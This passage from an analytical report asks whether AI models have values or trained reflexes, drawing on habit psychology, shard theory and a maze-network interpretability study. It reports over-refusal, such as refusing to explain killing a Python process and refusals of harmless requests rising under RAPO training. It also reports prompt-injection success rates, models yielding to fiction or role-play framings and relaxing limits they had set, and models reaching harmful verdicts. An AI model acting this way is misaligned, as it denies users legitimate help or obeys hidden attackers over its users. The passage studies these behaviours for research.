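where q is the share of the eight answers that were refusals. V is 1 if the answers always split evenly and 0 if they always agree. A 95 to 5 split gives 0.19. After only a fifth of the reasoning, V was already below 0.2 in every model, so the remaining four fifths seldom changed the outcome. Switching reasoning on, compared with leaving it off, changed the usual answer for at most 30% of requests. It didn't reduce both kinds of error in any of the models: three became more willing to comply with harmless and harmful requests alike, and the fourth became more likely to refuse both.

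The written reasoning sometimes shifted from leaning toward refusal to leaning toward compliance, or the reverse. Between 71% and 92% of these shifts had no significant effect on the answer. Most occurred when the answer was already nearly fixed. These measurements support a similar observation Millière made about R1.

This result doesn't prove that the models can't deliberate. As Ri and colleagues point out, deciding early is no fault when the request is clear, and the weighing might happen before the model has written anything. An experienced employee also recognizes most fraudulent calls at once. More importantly, some of the changes of direction did affect the answer, and 87% to 98% of those moved it the way the text indicated. That is deliberation on the process definition, though there isn't much of it, which suggests that these models differ from people in degree. Larger models may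 behave differently.

The best case for reasoning comes from *RAPO* (2026), which found that models devoted a larger share of their reasoning to safety when they refused a manipulative request than when they gave in. That share fell as the manipulation became more complex, when the models needed to think more about safety. But the causation could run the other way, since a model already heading for refusal will naturally write more about safety. RAPO's remedy is to train models to match the amount of safety reasoning to the risk. When Ri and colleagues tested this on Olmo 3, compliance with harmful requests fell from 70.6% to 17.7%, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 21.2% to 49.9%. Much of the apparent gain in judgment was therefore a greater readiness to refuse. Simply telling a model to think step by step had small and mixed effects on wrongful refusals in *Refuse without Refusal*,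 where the content of the training replies mattered more.

The evidence from the most capable commercial models is more favorable but less direct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports how often attackers succeeded with malicious instructions hidden in material the model read during a task. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with Anthropic's additional safeguards switched off.

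| Task | Opus 4.8, reasoning on | Opus 4.8, reasoning off | Opus 5, reasoning on | Opus 5, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 17.44% | 0.56% | 0.41% |
| Computer use | 7.14% | 6.21% | 0.54% | 0.39% |
| Web browsing | 31.5% | 17.8% | 3.70% | 4.30% |

Reasoning more than halved the attacks' success rate against Opus 4.8 in coding but nearly doubled it in browsing. It made little difference in Opus 5, and changing the model usually mattered more than changing the reasoning setting. Some of the improvement in coding may be because the attacking program had practiced on earlier models. These attacks also differ from the problem Millière describes, because the model mainly has to recognize that the instruction doesn't come from its user and doesn't have to weigh one norm against another.

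Anthropic's reviewers also looked at conversations closer to his concern. They found that Opus 5's remaining failures were concentrated in requests presented as mock-ups, fiction or role-play. Although Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 only with reasoning switched on, it found the model somewhat more susceptible than the earlier Claude Mythos 5 to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate, such as an academic exercise. Fable 5.1 also sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. These lapses were not pervasive, and the instructions Anthropic adds in its own app reduced them.

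The same reviews contain behavior that looks a lot like the careful employee's. When asked to help with a social media campaign, Fable 5.1 wrote the legitimate messages but declined to produce the posting schedule and fictional account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 raises concerns earlier than previous models, for instance by asking what something is for before starting to make it. So the gap has probably narrowed in the best models, but framing still affects them, and reasoning before answering doesn't by itself explain the progress.

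### Weighing reasons and having a value

The fourth step of Millière's argument contrasts weighing with following the strongest disposition. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because in Ross's account the strongest consideration also wins. A network might weigh reasons by letting dispositions compete, with no separate deliberator to judge between them. Whether the competition counts as weighing depends on where each disposition gets its strength. It counts if concern for the pensioner grows when she stands to lose more and stays the same when the man pleads harder, but not if his pleading can override concern about her loss.

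Such a capacity needn't involve explicit reasoning, as the father at the hot stove shows, and Millière himself says that training and reflection improve people's intuitive responses. Explicit reasoning can even lead to harm. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Chua, Thai and colleagues (2025) found that models drawn into moral trade-offs reached harmful verdicts at rates between 14% and 87%, depending on the model.

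An assistant could hold a value without having this capacity. It might treat harm to the pensioner as a reason in every conversation, under any wording, and still give in whenever someone described an eviction vividly enough, because it gave that harm the wrong weight. More training on the badness of fraud might not help, since the assistant already counts fraud as bad and has trouble only with weighing it against other considerations.

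Someone can also have the capacity without the value. The man writing to the pensioner may be good at weighing considerations, such as how much money she has, how likely she is to tell her daughter, and how hard he can press before she becomes suspicious. He considers her loss only because it might get him caught.

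## Habits, goals and cues in human conduct

When someone says that an AI system has reflexes instead of values, they are usually comparing it to a human being. Millière, for example, relies on people having a capacity to deliberate that models lack. But people also do a great deal out of habit, and small features of a situation can decide whether they act on their values. If people don't meet the standard either, a model that falls short of it might still have values in the sense that people do.

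Psychologists have studied a similar contrast for decades, between actions that serve a goal and habits that a cue triggers. They have a standard experiment for telling the two apart.

### Rats, levers and spoiled food

*Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) gives the example of switching on a light. A woman may press the switch because she wants to read, or because she has walked into a dark room and always presses it. In the second case she may go on pressing it after it has broken. Psychologists distinguish the two kinds of action with a test called outcome devaluation. They train an animal to do something for a reward, spoil the reward, and see whether the animal carries on. An animal that acted because it wanted the reward should now act less often, while one whose surroundings trigger the action directly should carry on as before.

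The last stage has to take place without rewards. If the lever still delivered the spoiled food, each unpleasant mouthful could teach the animal to stop, and even a pure habit would fade. Without the food, the animal has to rely on already knowing that the lever brings this food and that the food is now disgusting.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the test at Cambridge around 1980. In the first attempt, Adams trained rats for five days to press a lever for sugar pellets, then paired the pellets with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The rats kept pressing as often as rats that still liked the pellets. They pressed less once pellets began to arrive again, so they had learned to dislike the food, but this knowledge had not affected their pressing until then.

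With less training the result changed. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, had hungry rats press a lever for one food and gave them a second food free. They then used illness to teach some rats to avoid the food they had worked for and others to avoid the free food. The two aversions were about equally strong, but the rats that avoided the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the others. A general effect of illness can't explain this, since both groups had been ill. The rats must have learned which food the lever produced.

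In a 1982 experiment, Adams let some rats earn 100 pellets and others 500, at one pellet per lever press, and then made half of each group averse to the pellets. In a test without food, the aversion reduced pressing in the rats that had earned 100 pellets but not in those that had earned 500. When presses earned pellets again, the averse rats in both groups pressed less. The overtrained rats therefore disliked the food too, but kept working for it until they tasted it again.

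Adams's follow-up experiments indicate that habit formation depends on the spacing of practice and the animal's experience of the reward, not just on repetition. In one experiment, rats pressed as many times as the 500-pellet group but earned only 100 pellets. Those trained over two days stopped working for the spoiled food, while those trained over ten days kept working. In another, rats that received hundreds of free pellets with the levers withdrawn, and then a modest amount of lever training, also behaved habitually. Other researchers found that rats trained with two actions and two rewards stayed sensitive to the value of the food even after long training.

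An overtrained rat may still know the goal even when something keeps that knowledge from controlling its pressing. Nelson reports that when researchers temporarily shut down the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain, overtrained rats again took the value of the food into account. In *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues describe mice that learned to press the same lever for the same food in two contexts. A mouse would take the value of the food into account in one context but not in the other. The terms "habit" and "purpose" therefore apply to a mouse's pressing in a particular context rather than to the mouse as a whole.

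Outcome devaluation can show that an action depends on a consequence, but not whether the consequence is a good thing to care about. For example, a swindler passes the test if he stops writing letters once the stolen money becomes worthless to him.

### Attempts to train habits in people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues published what was for a long time the only experiment to show the effect of overtraining in people. Volunteers in a brain scanner pressed keys when they saw abstract images, each linked to one of two snacks. Sixteen volunteers trained for one day and 15 for three days. Each then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer appealing. In the test that followed, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

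De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce such an effect and failed each time. In the first experiment, students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. The researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist to see whether the students still pressed the pedal on that side. The second experiment used a loud noise instead of shocks. In the third, people learned which keys earned which rewards, and the researchers then told them that some rewards no longer counted. The last two, in New York and Amsterdam, closely followed Tricomi's procedure but without the scanner.

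| Experiment | People | Training compared | How the reward lost its value | More habitual after longer training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricomi and colleagues | 31 | 1 day or 3 days | Eating one snack until it lost its appeal | Yes |
| De Wit and colleagues, shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Disconnecting an electrode | No |
| De Wit and colleagues, keys and rewards | 43 | 1 day or 3 days | An instruction | No |
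| De Wit and colleagues, New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | Eating one snack until it lost its appeal | No |
| De Wit and colleagues, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | Eating one snack until it lost its appeal | No |

Whether they had trained for one day or three, people in New York and Amsterdam pressed less for the snack they were tired of. The data were nearly four times as likely if extra training had no effect on this as if it had one. This is moderate evidence, and De Wit and colleagues allow that much longer training might have had an effect. The Amsterdam volunteers who trained for three days were more likely to say that they had pressed without having to remember to, but they changed their behavior just as readily. An action can apparently feel automatic and still depend on the goal.

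Later attempts to replicate the overtraining effect failed, and researchers disagreed about why. In *Determining the effects of training duration*, Pool, Gera and colleagues ran Tricomi's task in several laboratories and again found no difference between short and long training. But about two thirds of the participants hardly adjusted when the outcome lost value. Pool and colleagues suggested that one day of training on the task is enough to form habits.

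In the newest study, *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a plainer explanation, that many of the supposedly habitual volunteers still wanted the food. Someone who has just eaten a bowl of crisps may press for more to eat later, to do well in the experiment, or because it is less boring than sitting still. The researchers therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money, and after the training told each of their 107 students that one of the two would now cost them money. Overtraining again had no reliable effect, although the statistical evidence that it had none was weak. Of the students, 71 clearly adjusted, and the proportion was higher after three days of training (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55). Students who adjusted less tended to rate the devalued reward as more pleasant, and the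 researchers found the same pattern when they reanalyzed data from the earlier replications. These correlations were modest, between 0.2 and 0.32, so they don't account for every volunteer who carried on pressing.

A person who keeps pressing a key after its outcome has lost value may not be acting from habit. Watson and colleagues point out that the person may be confused, may be exploring, or may never have learned which key brings what. Habit has become the default label for behaviour that the test doesn't show to be goal-directed, and "trained reflex" is often used the same way in arguments about models. If an assistant still refuses to write the bank letters after a teacher explains that they are props for a class on fraud, it may be reacting to words, or it may not believe the teacher. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues checked whether each student had taken in the change of value, and a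 fair test of a model would need a similar check.

None of this means that people lack habits. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people who said they usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. They also cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average, with a range from 18 to 254, much longer than the three days of key pressing.

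Time pressure also brings out habits. In the experiments reported in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people had to switch between two sets of learned responses, one of which they had practiced much more. When they answered within about half a second to a second, the heavily practiced responses intruded. When they took about two and a half to three seconds, the intrusions largely disappeared. Within the same person, then, the time available to answer partly determined which responses prevailed.

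### Values that need something to set them off

Pressing a lever or eating a snack is very different from being honest or kind. Social psychologists usually treat values as abstract goals, such as equality or security, that guide people across many situations, which is close to this report's working definition. But a person can hold a value for years without it affecting what they do on a given afternoon.

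*Motivated Decision Making* (Verplanken and Holland, 2002) reports six studies of how values affect choices. In some of them, people chose between consumer products, such as television sets, that differed in how environmentally friendly they were. People made greener choices after a task that brought the environment to mind, but only if the environment was central to how they saw themselves. The effect depended on both the cue and the value, so a classification that allows only one or the other can't describe these choices.

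In *Values as Truisms* (1998), Gregory Maio and James Olson suggested that people hold many of their values much as they hold the belief that one should brush one's teeth. Nearly everyone agrees, so hardly anyone has thought about why. In their experiments, people who analyzed their reasons for values such as equality often changed their minds about how important those values were. This makes human values look less deep, in at least one sense of the word, than people usually assume when comparing them with AI's. A student who has never asked why equality matters might be quite easy to argue out of it.

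Maio later studied how people get from an abstract value to a particular act. Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2009), in *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally*, observe that this step is harder than it sounds. Before a value can guide an act, a person has to recognize that it applies to the situation. One speaker may be taller than another without anybody thinking of equality. Somebody might think of it if one speaker gets much more applause, but perhaps that speaker gave the better talk.

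In their experiments, some participants thought about equality through a typical example, discrimination against women at work, and others through an unusual one, discrimination against left-handed people. Then, in what they believed was a separate study, everyone divided points between their own team and a rival team. Those who had considered the typical example divided the points more equally, although the teams had nothing to do with sex or handedness. When the researchers asked 20 students from the same university, nearly all condemned both kinds of discrimination. The typical example seems to have made participants readier to see the division of points as a matter of equality. It did not work by making them care more about equality.

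The same thing happens outside laboratories. A man who would never lie to a friend may claim a few extra miles on his travel expenses because it hasn't occurred to him that this is lying. We would normally point this out to him and see what he does, rather than conclude that he has no regard for honesty.

Some related evidence is much less reliable. *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009) reports experiments on priming, or bringing an idea to mind without asking anyone to act on it. Priming achievement made people do better on puzzles and help the experimenter less, while priming benevolence had the opposite effects. Priming security increased cleaning and reduced curiosity. This research built partly on a 2001 study by John Bargh and colleagues, in which words such as "succeed" improved performance on a word search. In 2013 Christine Harris and colleagues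 repeated two of Bargh's experiments and found no effect in either.

That doesn't directly test Maio's experiments, but it is a good reason not to rely on them. A 2016 meta-analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues pooled 133 studies of priming with words and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation, larger when people valued the goal in question. If published studies exaggerate the effect, as they often do in this field, the true effect will be smaller. The case for cue-dependent values has to rest mainly on experiments in which people knowingly thought about a value, and these too date from before psychologists routinely registered their study plans in advance.

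### Character that varies with the situation

The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed in 1995 that a personality consists partly of "if-then" patterns. Their main evidence came from a summer camp where observers recorded each child's behavior for more than 150 hours over six weeks. Two boys might be equally aggressive on average, but one would lash out when other children teased him and be docile with adults, while the other would get on with his friends and lose his temper when an adult told him off. These patterns were fairly stable from one set of occasions to another, so an average over all situations would have hidden what was most characteristic of each boy.

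An if-then pattern is a disposition with its conditions stated. Mischel and Shoda thought each pattern reflected how a child interpreted a situation and what he expected and wanted from it, so they didn't take the conditions as a sign that the boys lacked personalities. The first boy perhaps saw teasing, but not an adult's reprimand, as a threat to his standing.

In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris questioned the traditional assumption that a compassionate person will be compassionate in most situations that call for it. He collected experiments in which trivial circumstances seemed to matter more than character. In 1972, Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones. Of the 16 people who found a dime, 14 stopped to help a woman who had dropped her papers nearby, compared with one of the 25 who didn't find one. In a 1973 experiment,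 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students to give a short talk, along a route that took them past a man slumped and coughing in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, while 10% of those who had been told they were late did.

Based on such results, Doris replaces broad traits with narrow ones. On his view, a man who is reliably brave in rough seas but cowardly about illness has two local dispositions rather than courage. This position, known as situationism, seems to weaken the contrast between human values and a network's shallow dispositions, because the seminarians on their way to give a talk showed the same kind of unevenness that people take as evidence against a model's values.

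Situationism has weak points. Other researchers failed to reproduce the dime effect, though a difference as large as 14 of 16 against 1 of 25 should have been easy to reproduce if it was real. Darley and Batson thought some of the hurried students were torn because the experimenter was waiting for them. These students may have given a promise too much weight, but that failure of judgment doesn't show that they didn't care about the man in the doorway.

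A different reply concedes that virtue depends on situations but denies that this is a defect. Aristotle compared learning a virtue to learning a craft, and Julia Annas developed the comparison in *Intelligent Virtue* in 2011. A pianist responds to what she sees and hears without deliberating over each note, and faster than she could explain. But she isn't just repeating a routine, like someone who drives the same way to work every morning. She can adapt when the piano is stiff or the singer slows down, and she keeps trying to play better. On this view, an honest or kind person has also practiced until the right response comes without thought, and sensitivity to cues is a large part of what they have learned. For example, an experienced nurse notices that a patient has gone quiet, while a new nurse may just think the patient is easy to care for.

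The skill view explains how a response can be immediate and still intelligent, but it creates a problem for anyone who uses virtue as the standard for AI. Skills are uneven and take years to acquire, and most people never become very good at them. If most people haven't acquired the skill of compassion, as defenders of virtue often say in answer to Doris, then most people fail the standard too, and failing it wouldn't set a model apart from them.

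### Plans that put a reflex in the service of a value

People sometimes make themselves more reflexive on purpose. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studies implementation intentions, which are plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that". Unlike ordinary intentions, such as "I'll exercise more", they name a cue. In one of his experiments with Veronika Brandstätter, students agreed to write a report within two days on how they had spent Christmas Eve. About three quarters of those who also decided exactly when and where they would write did so, compared with about a third of those who didn't. Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 94 tests of such plans in 2006 and found an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations, which is large for a technique that takes so little effort.

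Gollwitzer's explanation is that the plan lets the situation trigger the action. When the moment comes, the person notices it quickly and acts without deciding again.

Now suppose the pensioner reads about fraud and decides that if anyone calls about her bank account, she will hang up and ring the number on her card. A month later the swindler calls with a kind voice and an urgent story. She hangs up halfway through his second sentence, without listening to his reasons or weighing them. The words "bank account" set off her response, so they fit the definition of a trigger, and she would have hung up just as quickly on her real bank.

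The call triggered her reflex to hang up, and she has that reflex because she values her savings. The reflex explains what happened on the telephone, and the value explains why she was disposed to respond that way. This is the main reason why dependence on a cue doesn't show that a value is absent. An investigator who varied the wording of a hundred calls to her and found that she reacted only to the mention of a bank account would learn how her disposition works but very little about what she cares about.

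Her plan also protects her from manipulation, because a swindler persuades by giving reasons and she has planned not to listen to them. Askell and colleagues concede that clear rules can similarly protect a model.

One objection is that the pensioner installed this reflex herself, whereas a reflex that developers train into an assistant, such as refusing certain wordings, may serve only the developers' values. A keyword filter also protects pensioners, and nobody thinks it cares about them. This is a good reason not to infer a value from a useful reflex, but it doesn't justify inferring that the value is absent. The line between habits people install in themselves and habits others install in them is also blurry, since most people's honesty began with parents who insisted on it. Whether a habit is their own seems to depend less on where it came from than on what they can do with it afterward.

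The cue in an implementation intention appears to lose its effect when the person no longer holds the goal, unlike the cue for an overtrained rat's lever pressing. Sheeran, Thomas Webb and Gollwitzer reported in 2005 that such plans helped people much more when they held the underlying goal strongly, and did little when the goal was weak or inactive. If that is right, a plan would pass the test of outcome devaluation, even though it runs as automatically as a habit.

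### Noticing that a habit has gone wrong

The best defense of the distinction is that a person can revise a rule when it fails to serve its purpose. Suppose the pensioner's bank calls about a real theft, and she hangs up as planned but forgets to ring back and loses £400. When she finds out, she sees that her rule has failed at the one thing it was for, and she decides to write down the caller's message before hanging up and keep the bank's number by the telephone. The keyword filter could never revise itself this way. It has no access to the purpose it serves, so it can't detect its own failures, and somebody else has to fix it.

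A habit that belongs to a value and a bare trigger both produce responses to cues, often without thought. One way to distinguish them is that a person who has the value can notice when the habit no longer serves it and repair the habit.

Repairing a habit is different from correcting a single response or learning from punishment. Nelson quotes a man who went to fetch his car, passed through the back porch, and found himself putting on his gardening boots and jacket. He presumably took them off again, but the porch would trigger the same response the next day. Likewise, the people who suppressed a practiced response when they had two more seconds blocked it without changing the habit. Punishment can weaken the habit itself. Adams's overtrained rats pressed the lever less when the sickening pellets came back, and as Nelson notes, this can happen simply because an unpleasant result weakens a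 habit. The rat doesn't need to recognize that pressing the lever no longer serves its purpose.

So repair in the strict sense requires that the person has some grasp of what the habit is for, recognizes that it is failing at this, and changes it for that reason, so that it works differently later. A fresh loss may draw attention to the failure, as it did for the pensioner, but the loss needn't be the kind that wears down a habit. She could have made the same change after reading about someone else losing £400.

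People often fail to meet this standard. Smokers know how their habit harms them, and Frankfurt's unwilling addict has been trying to change for years. Yet it would be perverse to say that someone who struggles against an addiction lacks the value that makes them struggle. The criterion must therefore count attempts to change, or at least regret, as well as success. It also can't apply to influences that people don't know about. If finding a coin in a telephone did make anyone more helpful, they were in no position to correct for it. And people often start to correct their conduct when somebody else complains. The man who padded his expenses needed a colleague to point out that this was lying, but it counts in his favor that the remark was enough.

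A deeper objection is that repair may itself be a habit. The pensioner reviewed her rule because losing money upset her, and perhaps she had learned as a child to ask what went wrong whenever she was upset. If so, a cue set off the review too. The same would be true of any habit she has of checking her reviews, so we never reach anything that isn't a learned response to a situation.

The objection is probably correct about how people work, but the criterion still holds. A bare trigger connects a cue to an action, while a repairing disposition changes other dispositions according to how well they serve some end. This difference in organization would remain even if both were made entirely of learned responses. The objection does imply that the difference comes in degrees. Someone may be able to review how she deals with callers but not how she deals with her son, who has been borrowing money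 from her for years.

The criterion is difficult to apply in practice to an AI model. Suppose an assistant refuses to explain how to kill a Python process. The user replies that Python is a programming language, and the assistant apologizes and gives the command. It may then answer similar questions properly for the rest of the conversation. But this isn't repair by the strict standard, because the network's parameters haven't changed, and the next user will meet the same refusal unless the system keeps notes or undergoes further training.

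The strict standard would also exclude a person with severe amnesia who sees that he has been rude, is sorry, and does it again an hour later because he has forgotten. We would attribute the repetition to his damaged memory and judge his regard for other people by what he does while he still remembers the mistake. It seems fair to judge a model the same way, by whether it corrects a mistaken response within a conversation and applies the correction to the cases that follow.

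Even then, a change of mind counts as correction only if something relevant prompted it. The programmer's remark about Python is relevant because it shows that the request involves no harm, whereas the "Please help" that changed GPT-5's answer has no bearing on whether the request is harmful.

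## Shard theory: values as context-dependent influences

If habits and values both consist of learned responses, it should be possible to describe how habits grow into values. Shard theory is an attempt to do this. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, set it out in September 2022 as an account of how people form their values. They hoped it would also help developers give AI systems good values.

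On this account, people have many separate influences on their decisions, rather than a fixed set of goals that they pursue everywhere. Each influence grew because some behavior led to reward, and it acts mainly in situations like the ones where the reward came. Turner and Pope call a set of influences that grew out of similar rewards a shard. A person might have one shard for juice, another for the company of friends, and a third for obeying teachers. Turner and Pope call any context-dependent influence on decisions a "value".

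### Three assumptions about the brain

1. The fine wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out close to random. Genes fix the general layout, but a child has to learn most of what the circuits do.
2. The brain constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, and adjusts when the prediction is wrong. This gives it a world model, meaning a picture of what is where and what leads to what.
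3. The brain has a built-in reward system that responds to things such as sugar. Reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, so that they become more likely in similar situations.

The first assumption limits what people can inherit. For example, the idea of death probably forms in a slightly different place in each brain, so Turner and Pope infer that no gene could connect it directly to a circuit for fear. People must instead learn to fear death, and genes can only influence that learning.

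The other two assumptions resemble how a language model is trained. Pretraining teaches the network to predict, and later training strengthens whatever produced replies that scored well. In both the brain and the language model, reward creates an influence on behavior that is not directed at the reward itself. A baby who has tasted something sweet after reaching for juice learns to reach for juice, not for the reward signal in its brain.

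### From a reflex to a plan

The main example is a baby who likes juice. The baby reaches out by chance, grabs a pouch and tastes something sweet. The reward strengthens the circuits that were active just before, including the one that moved the arm when a pouch was in front of the baby. The baby now reaches by reflex when juice is in view.

A little later the baby can keep track of things it can't see. Suppose it has some idea that the juice is behind it, and it happens to turn round. It sees the pouch, the old reflex takes over, and it tastes the sweet juice. This reward strengthens turning round when the baby's world model places juice behind it, so the cue is now a belief about the juice rather than the sight of it.

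The next step is crude planning. Some circuits respond to predictions, following a rule such as "if this movement would bring a pouch into view, make it". The rule applies to any movement whose results the baby can predict, so it soon applies to crawling to the kitchen.

Meanwhile other shards are growing, such as one for friendly adults. A baby that kept turning between the juice and an adult would get neither, so reward favors sticking to one plan. Turner and Pope compare the process to bidding. The juice shard raises the probability of plans that the world model predicts will lead to juice, and the adult shard does the same for plans that lead to an adult's company. Turner and Pope estimate that most shards pursue goals only in the sense that a thermostat or a bacterium does, and they don't mean that the brain contains little agents with plans of their own.

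For a neural network, a simple way to write this down is to let each shard add a number to the score of each action:

$$\pi(a \mid c) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_i s_i(a,c)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\sum_i s_i(a',c)\right)}$$

Here π(a | c) is the probability of action a in context c, and s_i(a, c) is what shard i adds to that action's score. Suppose an assistant can either write the swindler's letters or refuse. A helpfulness shard adds 1 to writing. A fraud shard adds 3 to refusing when the request contains the word "trick", and nothing otherwise. The assistant will refuse 88% of the time with the word and 27% without it. If the fraud shard responded to the pensioner's likely loss instead, it would add 3 in both cases. The formula is only one reading of the theory, which doesn't specify how the bids combine or how much each one counts.

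A shard should therefore also be strongest in the situations that formed it. "Context" here means the signals that reach a circuit from the rest of the brain, rather than the outside situation as an observer would describe it. If reward strengthened a circuit while the baby was looking at a kitchen table, that circuit will tend to become active when similar signals arrive, so in a park the child may not think of juice.

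### Why people help those nearby and obey those in charge

Turner and Pope apply shard theory to Peter Singer's drowning child. Nearly everyone thinks they would wade into a pond and ruin their clothes to save a child, but few people give the price of the clothes to save a child far away. On the shard account, most of us learned to help in the presence of people we could see and hear, who cried and then stopped crying or thanked us when we helped. A charity's appeal supplies few of the same signals. Someone who would wade in but ignores the appeal has an influence toward helping that rarely becomes active at a distance, and isn't necessarily a hypocrite.

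Shard theory explains Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments similarly. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers followed instructions to give what they thought were electric shocks, up to the maximum of 450 volts, to a man in another room. Children get many of their rewards for obedience from parents and teachers, so an official-looking experimenter in a laboratory should strongly activate the shards that those rewards formed. When Milgram put the man receiving the supposed shocks in the same room, 16 of 40 volunteers went to the maximum, and when volunteers had to press his hand onto a metal plate, 12 of 40 went that far. This fits the idea that concern for the man competes with obedience and grows stronger as he comes closer.

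But Turner and Pope gave this account after the results were known, and they concede that they couldn't have predicted the obedience rate. If only two volunteers had gone to 450 volts, they could have explained that by a strong shard against hurting people. Situationists also use findings like these to argue against broad character traits, so the experiments don't favor shard theory in particular. Shard theory adds that people behave differently in different situations because of their history of reward, and researchers could test this by comparing people with different histories.

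### What remains of the difference between a trigger and a value

In shard theory, a trigger and a value can be early and late stages of one process. The change is gradual, with no exact point at which the trigger becomes a value, but the value can do things the trigger couldn't. The two stages differ in three ways.

One difference between influences is how abstract the things they respond to are. The baby's first reflex responds to the look of a pouch, while the later shard responds to juice as the baby's world model represents it. Similarly, an influence on the assistant could respond to the word "trick" or to the prospect that someone will lose her savings.

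Influences also differ in the range of contexts in which they act. One might act only when the victim is a pensioner and the request is about a bank, while another might also act when a young man is about to sign a ruinous loan.

The last is whether the influence can steer plans. A reflex selects the next movement, but a mature shard can favor a long series of steps, none of which resembles anything rewarded before. An assistant that manages someone's mail for a week might have such an influence if it checked an unfamiliar list of recipients before sending anything.

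These differences don't have to develop together. An influence could respond to an abstract concept such as financial harm but act only in English conversations, or it could act in every context but affect only the next sentence. There may therefore be no single answer to how far a disposition has developed.

An influence that can steer plans can also change the strength of other influences. A man who cares about his health may walk home by a street with no sweet shop, so that nothing triggers his craving. The craving is then not reinforced, while his concern for health is, and over time the balance shifts towards health. For this reason, shard theorists expect the influences that are best at steering plans to end up in control. This offers an account of how the pensioner's rule about telephone calls, where a reflex serves a value, could develop.

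The juice example is hard to apply to language models because the order of events is different. The baby gets its reflex before it has much of a world model. A language model goes through pretraining first, so it can already represent fraud, old age and loss when refusal training begins. In principle, training could attach refusal directly to the prospect of harm, without a reflex stage. But in experiments, refusal training made models turn down harmless requests worded like harmful ones, which suggests that this doesn't happen automatically. If a model has both the word and the concept from the start, a trigger is more like a wrong connection than an early stage of growth, and more training of the same kind might not turn it into anything else.

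### A network that goes for the cheese or the corner

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a network much simpler than a language model. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a study Turner supervised, examines a network with 3.5 million parameters that moves through mazes toward a piece of cheese. A separate team led by Lauro Langosco had trained the network by rewarding it for reaching the cheese, which was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Going to the cheese and going to the top right therefore earned the same reward, much as the word "trick" and the prospect of a victim go together in refusal training.

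In new mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner. In 2022 Turner had informally predicted a similar case from shard theory. An agent trained in mazes with a red exit on the right might go right when it saw nothing red and toward red things when it saw them. Langosco's team had already shown that such networks can competently pursue the wrong goal, so the prediction wasn't blind.

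To find out what determined whether the agent went to the cheese or the corner, the researchers collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the two routes parted at some square and the cheese lay outside the training region. Always guessing "cheese" was right for 71.4% of the mazes. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the outcome from three distances and tested it on mazes not used to fit it. The table gives its accuracy with all three distances and with each one left out.

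| Information used to predict the outcome | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without the distance from the cheese to the corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from the parting of the routes to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from the parting of the routes to the cheese | 81.7% |

Taking the three distances into account removed a bit more than a third of the wrong guesses. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. The network was more likely to pursue cheese close to where cheese had been in training, as the theory would lead us to expect. Two sister networks, one trained with cheese only in the corner square and the other with cheese only in a two-by-two block at the corner, never pursued cheese outside the top-right five-by-five region.

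Mini and colleagues also give some weight to the straight-line distance. Walls make it a poor guide to path length, so a network that planned efficiently should ignore it and count steps. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby helps to trigger the pursuit. The evidence for this is thinner, since leaving that distance out makes a difference of only 0.7 percentage points. In four of the 13 networks they compared, its estimated effect was zero or slightly in the opposite direction.

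Behavior alone doesn't establish that there are two influences, because a single rule, such as "head for the corner and turn aside for cheese that isn't far out of the way", would produce much the same choices. The researchers therefore examined the network's internal activity. About halfway through the network, this activity consists of 128 grids of numbers called channels. The researchers picked out by eye 11 channels whose high values followed the position of the cheese, and replaced the activity in them with activity recorded in a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's most likely move where the routes split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%.

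A second version of the test gave a weaker result. Across every square in 30 mazes, the swap changed the move probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese position was random and 0.88% when it was the same. Swapping 11 other channels changed them by a little over half a percent in both cases. So the chosen channels carry the position of the cheese, but also other information.

The researchers could also steer the network without further training. Raising a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that layer, often sent the network toward the matching part of the maze, though this did not work for every part. They also calculated how the presence of cheese changed the network's activity. Subtracting that change while the network ran made it pursue the cheese much less, and adding a similarly calculated change for the corner made it head for the corner more. Doing both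 at once produced both effects, which is good evidence that the two influences are at least partly separate.

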